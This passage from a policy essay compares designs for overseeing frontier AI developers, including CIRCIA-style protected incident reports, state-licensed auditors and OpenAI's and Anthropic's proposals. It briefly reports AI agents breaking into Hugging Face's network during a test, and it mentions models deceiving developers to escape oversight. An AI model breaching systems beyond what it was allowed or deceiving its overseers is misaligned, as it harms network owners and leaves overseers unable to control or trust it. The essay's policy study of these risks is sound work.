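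3. Officials at any level of government generally may not use information that they obtained solely from the report to regulate or punish the company. Nobody can use the report as evidence against it in court.
4. If CISA believes that a company has kept quiet, it can ask for the information. If it gets no adequate answer within 72 hours, it can issue a subpoena. It may pass what it obtains that way to prosecutors and regulators.

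The Act cleverly treats the last two steps differently. A company that reports on time gets protection, while one that waits for a subpoena can lose it. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, the Act makes reporting less harmful to the company and silence more harmful. An institute with binding approval powers and no inspectors would do almost the reverse.

Under an exception to step 3, a regulator may use the reports if it expressly lets companies satisfy its own reporting rules by reporting to CISA. Companies have asked for this simplification because many already report incidents to several agencies. In September 2026 the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the new rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). But if a company sends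 one report in place of four, more officials may be able to use it.

The Act's reporting duties are not yet in force, so it has produced no evidence about candour. CISA missed the legal deadline for its detailed rule in October 2025, then its own targets of May and September 2026. It sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October, where it was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicted that the rule would take effect early in 2027. CISA estimated that its proposed version would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors.

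Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists companies' concerns about the draft: too many organisations would have to report, minor incidents would flood CISA, the rule overlapped with others, and it would collect sensitive information from victims. Only the last resembles the fear behind the silencing argument, and trust in CISA was not the industry's main complaint. However, Emil Sayegh, who runs the security firm CyberSheath, thought CISA's relationship with companies would change. He told Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) that the Act would turn the agency into "a meaningful enforcement authority".

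CISA still presents reporting as a joint effort. When it issued a more detailed form for voluntary reports in November, its acting cybersecurity chief, Chris Butera, said that "one organization's detection is another's protection". More than 1,200 people had attended its June meetings about the rule, which shows that companies were still willing to talk to CISA about its new powers but is little evidence of whether they will tell it about their own failures.

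The reporting forms may eventually provide a better measure. Answers to optional questions will count as part of a company's report, according to National Law Review. If companies leave more of them blank once reporting becomes compulsory, that would support the silencing argument's premise that firms will give what the law requires and little else (A3).

A similar law for AI would face two extra difficulties. A company that reports a cyberattack is usually its victim, whereas a developer whose agent broke into someone else's network caused the harm. Voters would find it harder to accept a ban on regulators using the developer's report, and the network's owner might too. The law would also have to define which incidents must be reported. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that, four years after CIRCIA, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident, and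 warned that AI laws could have the same problem.

Developers' own proposals show how much the definition of a reportable incident matters. In its June blueprint, OpenAI asked for reports of critical incidents "involving deployed models". That wording might have excluded its agents' attack on Hugging Face the next month, which happened during a test. Anthropic proposed reports within 15 days, but it would count loss of control only if it caused death or injury, although it had a separate category for models that deceive their developers to escape oversight. It also asked for an exemption from public-records laws, which would keep the reports confidential while letting officials act on them.

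The April failure would not be reportable under any of these definitions, because nobody has yet exploited it. Anthropic suggested legal protection for developers that share data on jailbreaks with the government and each other. This would cover the April failure, but developers could still choose not to share it. Protected reports would therefore help institutes learn from accidents more than prevent a dangerous launch, and they would not give testers access to any model before launch.

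### Auditors chosen by the developer or licensed by the state

Auditing has an advantage over the other four designs because the auditor works inside the company. In the example, the engineers wrote a note about the failure. An auditor reading the company's records might find that note even if nobody had mentioned it, whereas an institute testing the model from outside would have to rediscover the problem.

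Illinois has gone furthest of the American states. Its SB 315 follows California's disclosure rules but adds independent verification of key disclosures, according to Lehane (2026) in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Lehane's company, OpenAI, supported the bill. In California, two bills on auditors had passed the legislature by 9 September 2026 and were on their way to Governor Newsom. Lehane describes SB 813 as a process for designating qualified organisations to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and would set standards for their independence and transparency. As he describes them, neither bill would by itself oblige a developer to hire an auditor.

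Verifying a developer's disclosures is a narrower job than deciding whether its model is safe, since an auditor might correctly confirm that a company had followed a weak protocol. OpenAI proposed both kinds of review in its blueprint: a yearly audit of whether a large developer follows the rules, and periodic technical assessments by organisations certified by CAISI. The assessors would send their technical findings to CAISI, which could share them with policymakers and national security agencies. An engineer who answered an assessor's questions would therefore also be informing the government, though not a body that could block the model's release.

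Anthropic's framework gives more detail on what an evaluator could see and publish:

- It would get the developer's most capable models and the unredacted version of its latest risk report.
- It could ask relevant questions, and the developer would have to give reasonable answers.
- It would publish a review that said whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims and whether the developer had redacted too much.
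- It would have to protect confidential information, but could otherwise criticise the developer freely, including its conduct during the review.

These terms would give evaluators clearer rights to publish than either CAISI or AISI is known to have. If the terms worked as written, outsiders would learn about a developer's evasiveness from evaluators who had experienced it.

The obvious weakness of private evaluators is that the developer pays them. Anthropic acknowledged that companies might look for the least demanding evaluator, and suggested that government agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. A shared industry fund could pay the evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology questioned whether a private market was worth building for only about five frontier developers, and thought government assessors might be faster and more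 independent.

Audits can also come too late. Auditors who visit once a year could easily find the April note long after the June launch. Anthropic's risk reports would appear every six months, which is still slow for companies that release several models a year. Auditors could solve this by staying at the company permanently, but this would start to resemble the embedded supervision of some banks, and employees might become as guarded with them as with any official.

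No design does well on all four parts of access. The entries in this table are inferences, and each assumes that the law includes only that design.

| Design | Early access | Depth | Candour | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute approves protocols | To plans, not models | Good on written reasoning | Worst for bad news after approval | Decisions, perhaps with reasons |
| Separate tester and regulator | No better than now without a duty to supply models | Much as now | Depends on what the tester may pass on | The regulator's decisions |
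| Compelled access | Good if the law sets a date | Good for whatever the law lists | Much as now | Little in the Senate bill, more in OpenAI's plan |
| Protected reports | None | Only on the incident | Better for accidents | Mostly general lessons |
| Private auditors | Poor unless they are always present | Best for internal records | Good if they are independent and officials cannot easily punish what they find | Good if they control their own reviews |

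### What developers say they would accept

In March 2025 OpenAI asked for a purely voluntary partnership with the federal government and protection from liability. By June 2026 it was proposing compulsory tests and opposing blanket protection from liability for severe harms. On 9 September Lehane took a stronger tone, writing that AI's growing role in its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and urging Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. He also endorsed four California bills, including the two on auditors, and said that OpenAI had not previously supported some of them.

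Some of his requests would apply to events like those of the summer. If a model breached an organisation's security without authorisation during development or testing and reached protected systems or data, the developer would have to notify that organisation promptly. This would fill the gap in OpenAI's June blueprint, though the notice would go to the organisation and not necessarily to CAISI. He said the company also supported federal reporting of other serious incidents, but was still working out which ones.

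Lehane called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, but he did not propose that a regulator enforce them. The blueprint he cited leaves the decision to release a model with its developer. OpenAI was therefore asking for compelled access, reports and audits, but not binding approval.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to want a federal law. In the blueprint, it asked Congress to override state laws on the same risks once a national system was in place. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), and investors tend to prefer one set of rules to several. The proposal may still be sincere, but these incentives make OpenAI's support weaker evidence that the company would welcome close supervision.

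Anthropic accepts more. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency alone is no longer sufficient and that the government should have legal authority to block or deter dangerous releases. Anthropic published its framework on 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department barred foreigners from the company's newest models. The framework's protections would have constrained that decision considerably. The agency might have to persuade a court, would have to treat equally capable models alike, and could not disadvantage a developer for reasons unrelated to the risks. Anthropic would also leave state laws in force unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as the company's own proposals.

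The two companies disagree about whether CAISI should be able to block releases, which is the power that the silencing argument concerns. OpenAI opposes it, so it had an obvious opportunity to warn that developers would tell CAISI less if it had that power. The blueprint's passage on CAISI's role gives other reasons. OpenAI wants developers to remain responsible for their releases, and it prefers several sources of expertise to "a single institutional gatekeeper". Perhaps the company does not expect its staff to become less candid. But it would also be awkward for a developer to tell Congress that it would share less about its models' dangers with officials who could act on them.
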